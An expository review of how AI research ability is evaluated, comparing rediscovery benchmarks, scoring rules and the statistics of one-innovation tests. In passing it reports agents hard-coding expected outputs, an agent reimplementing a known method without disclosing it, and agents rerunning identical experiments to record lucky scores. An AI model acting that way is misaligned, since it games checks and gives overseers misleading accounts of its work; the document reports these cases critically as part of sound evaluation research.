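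A tester can check whether an explanation means anything by supplying wrong answers as well, like the decoys in a test of verification. Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, though their aim was to simulate schoolchildren's errors. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 mathematics problems with a student's wrong answer and asked it to write the student's reasoning.

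In one problem, Julia buys a packet of plastic spoons and gets 5 more from her husband. She uses 3 to taste her stew and has 12 left for the table. The packet held 10 spoons, but the supplied answer was 4. The model set up the equation x − 3 + 5 = 12 and correctly found x = 10. It then claimed that because she had used 3 of her original spoons, the packet held 10 − 6 = 4.

That last step is easy to spot, but most of the reasoning was more convincing. Another model, acting as an experienced teacher, rated how much each of the 26,584 pieces of reasoning looked like a typical student's mistake. It gave 67.3% the top score. Another 23.8% got the bottom score, mainly because the answer was forced on at the end, as with the spoons, or because the arithmetic was broken.

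Ikram and colleagues then hid the last line of each piece and had it finished by a small model trained to continue a student's errors. Only 42.9% of the pieces led to the intended wrong answer. The same check is useful when the supplied answer is right. If a reader who hasn't seen the answer can't reach it from the reasoning, the reasoning doesn't support it.

These figures show that a model can write such reasoning, not that it mistook the wrong answers for correct ones. The prompt attributed the wrong answer to a student and included the correct one. It also banned expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "actually", but allowed the model to say that no plausible mistake would lead to the wrong answer.

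To test whether a model understands a known solution, a tester should instead present right and wrong answers phrased the same way, as in a verification test, and check whether the model rejects the wrong ones.

Strong models do resist wrong answers on easy problems. Ikram and colleagues gave several models the beginning of a student's flawed reasoning and told them to continue it without correcting it. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the student's answer only 21.6% of the time and, against its instructions, gave the right answer 70.4% of the time. But it could solve these school problems by itself. A model that can't find a past innovation unaided has no answer of its own to compare with the one it receives, so it may be much easier to mislead.

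### Rebuilding a training record

If the model has to produce something that works, plausible writing is not enough. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* is based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed level of accuracy on eight processors as quickly as possible. Contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3 between June 2024 and May 2025. The benchmark turns 19 steps between successive records into tasks, leaving out one record that came purely from a software upgrade.

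An agent's score is the share of the human speedup that it recovers. If the human record fell from 10 minutes to 8, an agent that gets the program from 10 minutes to 9 scores 50%. It scores −50% if it slows the program to 11 minutes, and 150% if it reaches 7. Timing errors affect the score more when the two records are close together. If people saved only 3 seconds, an error of 1 second changes the agent's score by 33 points.

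Four models from early 2025 attempted every task with several ways of organising the search. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speedup on average. With hints, and a search that branched into several versions and tried to debug the broken ones, they recovered:

| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 43% | 16% | 23% | 18% |
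| Description in ordinary language | 17% | 7% | 16% | 14% |
| Short paper | 25% | 20% | 16% | 19% |
| All three | 46% | 41% | 26% | 20% |

So even the best agent, given three descriptions of the improvement, recovered less than half of it. These scores are now out of date, but they clearly show how an agent can fail even when it has the idea.

DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none. Without a hint, it often left the program almost unchanged and lost nothing, but with one it attempted a complicated change and probably introduced bugs. Extra information didn't always help. One record used FlexAttention, a programming tool that may have been too new for the models to know. When the researchers added a guide to the tool, o3-mini's score on that record fell from 10% to 6%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 9% to 7%.

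Errors also built up when the agent had to work from its own code. With all three hints, o3-mini recovered about 60% of the first improvement. When it continued from its own result, it recovered about 20% of the second improvement and none of the third. It recovered about 60% of the second when it started from the human program instead.

o3-mini fell 54 points short of the human records with every hint supplied and at least 80 points short without hints. If the hints did no harm, more than half of the larger shortfall would have remained even if the model had thought of every idea itself. No one can tell from the score without hints how much of the failure came from a lack of ideas.

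It is also doubtful how many of these ideas were innovations. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, sorted the speedrun's records up to March 2026 by where their ideas came from. Ideas imported from elsewhere made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times, and invented ones 1.6 times. Multiplied together, these factors roughly equal the total speedup of 31 times. METR counts one invention in the first 20 records, a training method called Muon, and the benchmark's tasks come from almost exactly that period. Most of the tasks therefore require an idea that somebody had already published.

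### What agents have done on the speedrun since

By 2026, agents could do much more than copy one change at a time. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by two agents, one based on Claude Opus 4.7 and the other on GPT-5.5. They competed on another track of the contest, where only the training method and its settings can change, and the winner needs the fewest training steps. In about 10,000 runs, the Claude agent got down to 2,930 steps, beating a human record of 2,990.

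It did so largely by reimplementing, tuning and combining methods that people had posted publicly. When Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, neither agent improved on the baseline. People also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on the agents, and the Claude agent found one important method only because a restart made it look at the public proposals again.

For Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, agents had no internet access and no hints. The company ran 18 models on the same track, starting from a baseline of 3,290 steps. The human record had by then fallen to 2,600. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 2,726 steps. The speedrunning benchmark's formula, with steps in place of minutes, gives

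(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 / 690 = 81.7%

Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6% of the gap and GPT-5.6 Sol closed 35.9%. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the successful ingredients all resembled ones in the literature. The models may have read about many of them in training, so the test doesn't separate rediscovery from memory.

The 81.7% also can't be compared directly with the scores below 20% from 2025. Counting steps removes the need to write very fast code, which the contest against the clock rewards. Fable 5 had almost nine days, while agents in the older benchmark had at most 20 hours. Prime Intellect also continued only the most promising run of each model, although two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps after a day, or 8% of the gap. In a test by the company Intology that Prime Intellect cites, again without internet access, agents given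 about 2.7 days recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

Prime Intellect's logs are more informative about why the models differed. Almost all of them came up with the same winning ideas, but the weaker ones often dropped those ideas after bad experiments. They gave up on a whole family of methods after one unlucky run, or took a crash in their own program as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned the useful technique of rescaling the rows of the model's updates because of its own scaling bugs. The best models repeated borderline experiments and went back to ideas that had failed earlier. Opus 5 set a new record by retrying a setting after the rest of its method had changed.

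The logs show that Grok 4.5 thought of the technique but failed to implement it. A tester who looked only at the final programs, which leave the technique out, might conclude that the model never thought of it.

### Replicating published figures

Papers give an agent less to work with than pseudocode does, because they report an innovation and its results but usually leave out many of the details needed to repeat the work. In *Replica*, a set of 310 tasks from 100 papers on machine learning and its use in science, an agent gets a paper with one results figure blacked out. It has 60 minutes and one seventh of a processor to run the experiment and draw the figure. If the full experiment is too large, the agent has to design a faithful smaller version.

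In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) built these tasks and used 242 of them to train an agent called Faraday. The other 68 came from papers on AI for science, a field the training tasks didn't cover. Faraday is a fairly small model, with 27 billion parameters. It decides what to do and has a coding agent based on GPT-5.5 write the programs.

An agent that has read a paper can often guess what the missing figure should look like and draw it without running the experiment, which is the coding equivalent of writing reasoning backwards from an answer. The judge, another agent based on GPT-5.5, therefore inspects the programs and can rerun them. It scores how well the figure matches the original, whether the experiment really tests the paper's claim, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether it cheated.

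By these scores, Faraday beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine learning tasks and 60% of those in the new field, where its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. Falck and colleagues report that Faraday more often implemented the mechanism behind a claim, while the other agents sometimes wrote the expected output directly into the program.

Faraday learned from the scores of the same kind of judge, so it may partly have learned what that judge scores highly. Researchers who compared attempts preferred Faraday's, but the judge had already rated Faraday's higher in those comparisons. The papers are also well known and the agents had internet access, so some agents may have recalled the missing results or found them online.

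Even so, the comparison with GPT-5.5 is informative. Faraday relied on GPT-5.5 to write its code, so the improvement must have come from better decisions about what to build, what to leave out and what to check. Rebuilding an innovation therefore takes more than programming skill, particularly when the description is incomplete.

But the paper has already supplied the innovation, so none of those decisions requires the agent to come up with it. If an agent fails here, it has failed at engineering, which here includes designing and checking experiments, and the tester shouldn't count this as a failure to innovate. The version with the full solution is therefore worth running first.

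## Scoring an answer that differs from the original

A model that isn't shown the original solution may give a different answer. This isn't a problem in the training speedrun, where answers are scored by training time and any change that makes training faster gets credit. Most research problems have no comparable measure, so the tester has to decide whether to count only answers that match the historical solution or any answer that solves the problem.

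The first rule requires only a comparison, but a model fails if it finds a different solution, even a better one. The second gives that model credit if its solution works, but somebody has to decide whether it does, and a judge who doesn't try it out can mistake a well-written proposal for a working one.

### Ten answers and three scores

*AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) gave models research problems taken from recent papers. One problem was how to make an AI agent much faster when every action has to wait for a call to a remote service, while guaranteeing that the agent behaves exactly as before. The published solution uses speculative execution, a technique borrowed from computer processors. A small, fast model guesses the agent's next actions, and the system starts carrying them out in parallel, then checks the guesses against the agent's real choices and discards the wrong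 ones.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at this problem, and the tester builds and runs all of them. Under partial credit, an attempt earns a third of a point for each of the three parts of the published idea that it includes.

| Attempts | What they propose | Exact match | Partial credit | Solves the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guess, run ahead and check | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Guess and run ahead, but never check | 0 | 1⅓ | 0 |
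| 4 | Store earlier results and reuse them, which turns out to be fast and exact | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | Something too vague to build | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | 10% | 23% | 50% |

Partial credit measures something different from the other two scores and isn't a compromise between them. It gives points to the two attempts that leave out the check, although these can't guarantee the same behaviour, and none to the four that work by another route.

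Exact match measures whether the model can find this particular idea. Partial credit measures how much of the idea it found, which helps the tester decide what hint to give next. The success score measures whether the model can solve the problem at all, which is what matters to someone who wants a faster agent. Reporting the 10% as evidence that AI can't solve such problems is a mistake, because it is the wrong score for that question.

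The tester arrived at 50% by running all ten attempts. A judge who only read the proposals might overlook the missing check and pass those two attempts as well, which would raise the score to 70%.

### Real alternatives or a lenient judge

Mishra and colleagues used both outer scores on a large scale, without running anything. They started with 1,214 papers accepted at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. A model turned each abstract into a short problem statement that left out the solution. A second model, the solver, proposed a solution in three to five sentences, without web search or access to papers. It criticised its own drafts, and another model could also reject them, up to 20 times each, though half the problems took no more than about six model calls in total.

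Finally, a judge model gave each proposal two marks out of 5, one for how well it solved the problem and one for how closely it matched the published abstract. The paper is inconsistent about whether the pass mark was 4 or 5. The best solver, GPT-OSS-120B, passed on 74% of the problems but rediscovered the published solution on only 19%. The other two solvers did much worse on both.

Mishra and colleagues conclude that most of the successful proposals were valid alternatives, and that the models were solving problems rather than recalling solutions. The other possible reading is that the judge passed many proposals that wouldn't work. Their own check on the judge gives some support to this second reading. They repeated the scoring with a different judge model and got these results:

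| Solver | Success, first judge | Success, second judge | Rediscovery, first judge | Rediscovery, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 74.1% | 84.1% | 19.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen-235B | 43.8% | 67.0% | 7.7% | 7.8% |
| Mistral-24B | 34.6% | 50.5% | 6.4% | 6.4% |

The two judges, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen-235B, gave almost identical rediscovery rates, but the success rates they gave differed by 10 to 23 percentage points. This makes sense, since comparing two texts is easier than predicting whether an untested method will work. Both judges ranked GPT-OSS-120B first, so the ranking of the best solver is fairly reliable, but the success rates are not. Both judges were also solvers, so either may have favoured its own work. This is hard to check because the paper's text and captions are inconsistent about which judge gave which scores.

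The low rediscovery rate also has causes that have little to do with ability. The solver had instructions to propose something novel and non-obvious, which steer it away from the most natural solution. A two-sentence problem statement leaves out many of the details that led the original researchers to their method.

Sometimes, though, the problem statement gives away too much. One problem was how a memory model could store hierarchies, given that Euclidean (flat) geometry distorts tree-like structures. GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral-24B both proposed the published idea of using hyperbolic geometry, whose curved space has more room for branching. Mishra and colleagues present this as a clean rediscovery, but the problem statement had already ruled out flat geometry.

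Some of the different answers look like real alternatives. One paper used an approach inspired by neuroscience to improve how well a network for analysing graphs judges its own uncertainty. The models instead proposed standard statistical methods, which Mishra and colleagues consider technically sound. For speeding up agents, by contrast, GPT-OSS-120B proposed storing results and batching steps, and Mistral-24B proposed compiling the agent to run locally. Mishra and colleagues think both proposals treat the symptom rather than the cause. They see a general pattern in which models combine methods within a field but rarely bring in ideas from another.

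### What the expert study can settle

To check the model judge, Mishra and colleagues asked 20 AI researchers to compare pairs of solutions without knowing where they came from. The problems came from papers submitted to the 2026 conference, which were newer than any of the models' training data. Each researcher saw eight pairs, and 108 of the comparisons were between a model's solution and the published one.

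The researchers judged that the model's solution solved the problem better in 61 of the 83 comparisons where they had a preference (73.5%), and another 25 were ties. They also found the models' solutions more original (65.2%) and about equally feasible (52.6%).

So the model judge was not just passing proposals that experts would dismiss on sight. But the experts only read the solutions and did not implement them, and the instructions suggested spending three to four minutes per problem. The experts also disagreed a lot about which solution better solved the problem. Their agreement was 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

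A shared preference for something other than correctness could explain the result. The model wrote its proposal for the exact problem statement the experts saw, while the researchers had written theirs for the full problem, including whatever the statement left out, so the model's answer may have seemed more relevant. Disagreement alone can't explain the result, because random choices would have split the 83 comparisons roughly in half.

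In a smaller tournament that Mishra and colleagues judged themselves, the human entries instead won 17 of 18 comparisons. Those entries were the papers' original abstracts, which may have given them an advantage because abstracts often report how well a method worked.

The expert study shows that models can write short proposals that experts, after a few minutes' reading, like at least as much as the published ones. We can't tell from this how many of the proposals would work. To find out, someone would have to build a random sample of, say, 50 of the proposals judged successful and test them against the published methods. If 40 worked, the 74% would be roughly right, but if only 10 did, most of it would come from lenient judging.

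### Matching findings claim by claim

When the past result is a finding rather than a method, the agent can run an experiment and the tester can score what it reports. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used 30 published findings about how language models behave. Agents received the research question and practical details, such as the datasets and how to measure the results, but not the original experiment or its conclusion.

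One question was how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text. The published answer is a U-shaped curve, with accuracy highest when the information is at the beginning or end and lowest when it is in the middle. One agent reported only that accuracy drops after the beginning, overlooking a slight recovery at the end in its own data.

To score such answers, a model splits the agent's conclusion and the published one into separate claims and looks for matches. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that match the paper, and recall is the share of the paper's claims that the agent found. The F1 score combines them:

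F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the paper makes three claims and the agent makes five, two of which match, precision is 40%, recall is 67% and F1 is 50%. An agent that lists every finding it can think of will raise its recall but lower its precision, so guessing widely is not a good way to raise F1.

In runs from August 2025, the best agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, averaged an F1 of 46.7 out of 100. The other three averaged between 31.9 and 41.9. These agents are now out of date, but the variation between their runs still shows the risk of relying on a single run. On the question of whether models can tell that they are being evaluated, Claude Code averaged 66.7 over three runs with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect scores and a zero would give. A single run would have shown either complete success or complete failure.

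Wang and colleagues traced each error to a stage of the research, using a model to suggest the cause and then reviewing its suggestions. Most errors came from planning the research or drawing conclusions from the evidence, rather than from writing or running the code. But they count using a different method from the original researchers as a planning error, so a plan that is merely different can get the same label as a bad one.

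In one of the hard tasks, agents had to find out whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs for patients of certain races. The original researchers removed all racial cues from the patients' notes, then added back one label at a time. According to Wang and colleagues, the agents skipped the first step, which left other cues in the notes that could affect the predictions. Skipping that step was a real flaw, and two of the four agents scored zero in every run.

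However, the paper's appendix reproduces one agent's report that does describe removing the cues, from the notes of 100 patients. The agent then varied only the label and found no significant difference. It could read only 182 of the model's 500 responses, so it may well have missed a real effect. The effect may also be weaker than the original study suggested. The scoring can't distinguish these cases, because any finding of no difference contradicts the published one and counts as wrong.

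Wang and colleagues checked whether their scoring penalises good work. When they sorted the claims that didn't match the papers, only 4.5% to 10.9%, depending on the agent, were plausible alternative conclusions. Most of the others contradicted the paper or didn't address the question. This is good evidence that the low scores mainly reflect bad answers, but it isn't conclusive, because a sound result that conflicted with the paper would be counted as a contradiction.

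### A checklist of smaller findings

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) used a checklist to score whole investigations. It tested Station, a system in which six AI agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and read one another's papers. Before any runs, Du and Chung divided the main findings of each of three conference papers into 10 to 12 smaller findings. Station's final report earned one point, with no partial credit, for each smaller finding that it stated, supported with evidence and didn't contradict elsewhere.

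Station recovered 62.7% of the findings on average, while two other systems, given the same amount of time for experiments, recovered between 14% and 21%. The papers may have been in the training data of all the models. But the other systems ran on the same models as Station, so memorisation alone can't explain the difference.

The 62.7% is a recall score, so it isn't comparable with the F1 scores in FIRE-Bench. Wrong or trivial extra claims don't lower a report's recall, and these reports ran to about 8,000 words.

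The checklist was easy to apply consistently. An author of one of the original papers used it to mark six reports without knowing which system had written them, and agreed with the model judge on 64 of 66 verdicts. This shows that the judge applied the checklist properly, but the checklist may still leave out findings that matter.

That author's paper showed that an AI trained on a box-pushing game plans its moves internally. Some checklist items for the paper describe the original experiment as well as its result. One requires the system to change the AI's plan on levels specially designed to have both a short and a long solution. A system that changed the AI's plan just as convincingly on other levels would not get the point for that item.

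The items for another paper, about how a type of network remembers past inputs, are broader and explicitly accept equivalent mechanisms. Station still recovered only 41.9% of that paper's findings. Its agents often tried to improve the network's memory instead of explaining how it forgets. Du and Chung consider this work scientifically valuable, but most of it earned no points.

One of the box-pushing paper's authors also rated 24 of the agents' research proposals that fell outside the checklist, and gave 18 of them a 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly for dwelling on minor details. This suggests the checklist didn't miss much, but the other six proposals could earn no credit even though the rater found them at least moderately interesting. The rater also naturally preferred the original paper's questions, and Chung was one of that paper's co-authors, so an outside expert's rating would be stronger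 evidence.

### Matching ideas to later papers

Evaluators can also compare a model's ideas with everything researchers published afterwards, instead of with one paper. In *HINDSIGHT*, Jiang (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B write 200 research ideas on ten AI topics. For half of them, the model could consult papers from before June 2023, and for the other half it had only the topic name.

Software then compared each idea with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months. An idea that wasn't similar enough to any of them scored zero. Otherwise it received the score of its highest-scoring match:

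score = 0.6 × citations (scaled from 0 to 1) + 0.4 if the paper appeared at a leading conference

When scored against later research, the ideas written with access to papers averaged 0.297 and those written without it averaged 0.119. In the first group, 81% of ideas matched at least one later paper, compared with 42% in the second. A model judge gave the two groups almost the same average rating, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10, and rated the ideas written without papers as more novel. Among the ideas written with papers, those the judge rated more novel tended to score lower against later research, with a correlation of −0.29.

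Jiang concludes that model judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. Some examples fit this well, such as a game-theoretic framework for aligning groups of AI agents, which the judge gave 8 out of 10 although it was too vague to match any paper. But the method itself also partly produces a negative correlation with novelty, because an idea that nobody else had in those 30 months scores zero however good it is. Jiang acknowledges this bias towards conformity.

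The scores may measure less foresight than the method intends. The median idea in the better group scored 0.403. A paper at a leading conference gets 0.4 before anyone cites it, so citations added almost nothing. The gap between the groups also depends on how similar an idea has to be to count as a match. Jiang set the threshold at 0.96, and nearly all the similarities fell between 0.91 and 0.98. The better group scored only 1.1 times as high as the other with a threshold of 0.93, but 3.8 times as high with 0.965.

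The model's training data also ran to December 2023, six months into the period it was supposed to predict. Jiang calls these six months a safety margin, but they weaken the test, because the model may have been trained on some of the papers it appeared to predict.

Ideas written with papers at hand may also match later papers simply because they are more specific and use the same vocabulary. A good control would compare all the ideas with papers from before June 2023 as well. If the better group resembled the old papers just as closely, its advantage would have little to do with anticipating new research.

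### Good predictions and poor explanations

An answer can also solve the problem as the tester measured it and still miss what made the original valuable. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores prediction and explanation separately, on 26 partly solved problems in fields from neuroscience to plasma physics. An agent has up to four hours to run experiments, mostly in simulators, and then submits a description of the mechanism it found and a program that uses that mechanism to make predictions.

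The prediction score measures the program's accuracy on new data. For the insight score, two judge models answer about 12 yes-or-no questions per problem, written with experts. For a problem about Antarctic ice shelves, one question is whether the mechanism explains why ice deforms differently when compressed than when stretched.

| | Prediction | Insight |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% |
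| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Human scientists' solutions | 48.8% | 69.7% |

The paper's results put the best agents just below human scientists at prediction, although its abstract reports that agents surpass them. The gap in insight is much larger. In one neuroscience problem, an agent adjusted the strength of the connections between simulated nerve cells until they produced the desired response, then presented the fitted result as the mechanism. Scoring predictions alone would have missed the gap in insight, because two agents predicted almost as well as the human scientists.

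Some of that gap comes from the scoring. Many of the questions drew on insights that human scientists had already published, which favours the human solutions, and an agent earns nothing for an insight the questions don't cover. When Geng and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 the questions in advance on two problems, insight added 32.5 and 15.8 more points to its overall score. On those problems, the agent could explain more than it had but hadn't known what the experts wanted explained. Geng and colleagues rightly reply that scientists facing a new phenomenon aren't given the questions either, but the questions still reflect one group's choice of what was worth asking.

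The judges may also have been too generous, because they could run further experiments to work out what followed from an agent's mechanism. When they couldn't run these experiments, Claude Fable 5.1's insight score fell from 42.4% to 22.7%. The lower score is the better measure of what the agent itself discovered, and the higher one measures how much another researcher could get out of its work. A fusion expert who reviewed several submissions on one problem thought Fable 5.1's was the best, but closer to a master's student's work than a researcher's.

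## What one innovation can show about automated research

Even if a tester keeps the answer out of the model, allows a fair budget and scores the result properly, the test covers only one innovation. Most people want to know about research in general, so they are tempted to conclude from a failure that the model cannot do research, or from a success that it can.

### One failure and one success

Owen and Bye's test, which produced the 15% figure, is a clear recent example of the first inference. The innovation was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI processor) and no internet access.

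On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gains. But its method slowed training, and part of the improvement came from outside the scope of the task. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after allowing for both. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is "far from automating AI R&D".

The researchers don't simply infer from a model's failure that it can't succeed. They describe the results as early, plan to expand the test, and note that recent models score far better than models would have a year ago. They also scored performance, so a technique quite unlike SDPO could have passed. Still, their conclusion covers all of AI research and development, and the new evidence for it comes from one paper.

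Some people have proposed a similar test with a more famous innovation. They would train a model only on text up to 2016 and see whether it comes up with the transformer, the 2017 network design that today's language models are based on. The Einstein Test follows the same plan with scientific breakthroughs.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model rediscovered four of the five key insights behind an unpublished machine learning task, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, found two. This result alone does not establish that Mythos Preview can do AI research.

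Anthropic's staff had used the model extensively in their daily work, and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. In a survey of 18 people at the company, one thought it could already stand in for an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic gave more weight to this broad, informal experience than to one successful rediscovery, although it admits that the basis for its judgement is hard to show to outsiders. This weighting seems right, because the five insights all belong to one task and so are not five independent tests.

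### How little one result rules out

Let p be the share of comparable innovations that a model would find within the budget. If a tester draws n of them at random, the chance that the model finds none is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Different innovations tried, none found | Upper bound on the share the model would find |
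|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

A model that would find 95% of such innovations could therefore fail on the one it is tested on, and a model that would find only 5% could succeed.

Even these limits apply only if testers pick the innovation at random. They usually pick one because it is famous, recent or convenient, and then no formula can be used to generalise from the result to other innovations.

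Repeating the test on the same innovation doesn't solve the problem. Even 128 failures on one algorithm, which put an upper bound of about 2.3% on a model's success rate for that algorithm, provide almost no evidence of how the model would do on another.

The size of this effect depends on how much success rates vary between innovations. If a tester tries k innovations with m attempts at each, then

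variance of the estimated average = B/k + W/(k × m)

Here B is the variance between the innovations' success rates, and W is the average variance between attempts at the same innovation. Making more attempts per innovation shrinks only the second term.

The first version of *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, from April 2026, has enough data for an example. Without hints, Qwen3-4B-Thinking had a success rate of 0% on five of ten algorithms and 15.6%, 22.7%, 44.5%, 64.8% and 70.3% on the others. The variance between algorithms (B) is therefore about 0.071, and the average variance between attempts at the same algorithm (W) is about 0.099. If the average success rate is estimated from 128 attempts at one algorithm, the standard error is about 27 percentage points, and it would still be about 27 with a million attempts. With a single attempt at each of ten algorithms,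 it is about 13.

In the revised version, the same model had a success rate of zero on 10 of the 20 algorithms and above 90% on three. A tester who picked just one algorithm at random could therefore conclude that the model can't reinvent algorithms or that it nearly always does.

Testing on only one badly chosen algorithm can reverse the ranking of two models. In the April version, Qwen3-4B-Thinking averaged 21.8% without hints, while the larger Ministral-3-14B averaged 3.9%. On Prim's algorithm, however, Ministral succeeded in 19.5% of attempts and Qwen in none.

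### When a single failure does count

We usually learn more from a success than from a failure, provided the answer hasn't leaked. Suppose a model is equally likely to be a fairly good inventor, which would find 30% of comparable innovations, or a poor one, which would find 5%. A success raises the chance that it is the good one from 50% to 86%. A failure lowers that chance only to 42%, because even the good one fails most of the time. It takes about ten failures, on different innovations, to bring the chance below 5%.

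This doesn't quite refute Owen and Bye's conclusion, because their claim is about full automation, which is a much higher standard than being a fairly good inventor. If a system able to automate AI research would match 95% of comparable human innovations, it would fail a fair test only 5% of the time, while the 30% inventor would fail 70% of the time. If the two were equally likely beforehand, one failure would cut the chance that the model can automate research from 50% to about 7%.

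So a single failure can be good evidence against full automation, but it can't show how far away automation is. A system that could match 80% of human innovations would still fail one test in five, and few people would call it far from automating research. Establishing the distance requires either more innovations or other evidence. A score as low as 15% is a little evidence that automation is far away, but a model may easily get 15% on one innovation and 100% on the next.

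Both models tried the same innovation, so they don't count as two separate tests of this. If SDPO happens to be unusually hard for current models, it was hard for both.

### Reasons a failure may mislead

Famous breakthroughs make exceptionally hard tests. The transformer and general relativity are famous partly because so few people could have come up with them. Most progress is more ordinary. By METR's count, only one of the first 20 records in the NanoGPT speedrun came from an invention.

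Testing a model on one innovation can also amount to comparing it with an entire field. If 1,000 researchers each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of solving a problem this year, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will solve it. If one does, the solution looks like something humans can do. But a researcher picked at random would fail 99.9% of the time, so a model's failure to find the same solution doesn't show that it can't do research.

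A human baseline would correct for that. The tester would give the same problem and budget to experts who don't know the answer and count how many find it. Nobody knows what that number would be for SDPO. Zhao and colleagues published a related form of self-distillation the same year, which hints that specialists could have found the idea. If several groups were close to it, the agents' failure to find SDPO means more than a failure to find relativity would.

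Anthropic had no direct baseline for its five insights either. Its testers used a simplified version of the task to estimate that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to come up with, test and implement what Mythos Preview found. This is a useful estimate of how long the work takes, but it doesn't show how many engineers would succeed.

A model can also fail because its budget is too small. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as severely short of time and treats the result as a lower bound. But Anthropic also says the model judged the quality of its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions, so lack of time alone can't explain why it missed the fifth insight.

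The transformer proposal would be seriously flawed if it accepted only the historical answer as correct. A model trained on text up to 2016 might suggest a different network that works just as well, but score nothing because nobody ever built it.

### Reasons a success may mislead

One obvious problem is contamination, where a model has already seen the solution in its training data. Owen and Bye also ran their task on newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reimplementing SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its write-up, but it had searched the starting code for the name. A tester who saw only the score and the write-up could have mistaken the result for a discovery.

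Unlearning reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the April version of the algorithm study, the researchers gave the unlearned Qwen3-4B-Thinking another round of training meant to make the forgetting more robust. The model could still solve the same set of algorithms without hints. This makes it less likely that the successes came from poorly suppressed memories, though the researchers say they can't rule that out.

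The problem statement can help too, as it does with Strassen's algorithm. In April, two of the algorithms that Qwen3-4B-Thinking recovered most often were Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the Gray code, which orders binary numbers so that neighbours differ in one digit. The researchers point out that these problem statements leave few possible solutions. A model that solves them has done some of the work of invention, but the problem statement already supplied much of it.

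The transformer test would leak in the same way. A model asked for a better network architecture already knows to work on the architecture. In 2016, a researcher could also have worked on the data, the training method or the hardware, with no guarantee that any of these would help.

Allowing many guesses makes this worse. In one version of the proposal, the model generates 1,000 ideas and another model compares them with what researchers later invented. If the second model wrongly reports a match for 0.5% of bad ideas, the chance of at least one false match among 1,000 bad ideas is over 99%.

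When a score is a measurement that varies between runs, a lucky result can look like an improvement. In one case Anthropic describes, Mythos Preview finished speeding up a program, then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code. It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded a lucky 7.473 as a new best. Both agents in Owen and Bye's test also reran near-identical training runs to get better scores.

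Accounts of a model's research can also leave out what people contributed. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some Anthropic staff believed that it had independently made major research contributions. When Anthropic followed up on each claim, it found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic checked only the positive claims, so it may have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

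Anthropic warns that its rediscovery task may suit AI unusually well, because it is well defined, gives fast and clear feedback, and depends little on other code or earlier research. Success on it is weak evidence of how AI would perform on projects where it takes months to learn whether an idea was good.

These biases don't cancel out, but only some of them matter for any particular result. Contamination can't explain a failure. If anything, it makes the failure more striking, as when Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper and it still fell short of the published result. A small budget makes a test harder, so it can't explain a success. Before drawing a conclusion from a failure, the tester should therefore check whether the test was too hard, and before drawing one from a success, whether it was too easy.

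### From ten algorithms to twenty

The two versions of *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* show how much a conclusion can shift even when a study covers more than one innovation. In April, after testing models on ten algorithms, the researchers wrote that their results suggested "a genuine capacity for algorithmic invention beyond memorized retrieval". In the revised version, which covers 20 algorithms, they conclude that the models have a limited ability to reinvent algorithms.

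One might guess that the ten new algorithms were harder and dragged the results down. For the best model, this is not what happened:

| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, after unlearning | April version (10 algorithms) | Revised version (20 algorithms) |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once, no hint | 50% | 50% |
| Average success rate, no hint | 21.8% | 30.1% |
| Average success rate, central idea | 48.5% | 38.8% |
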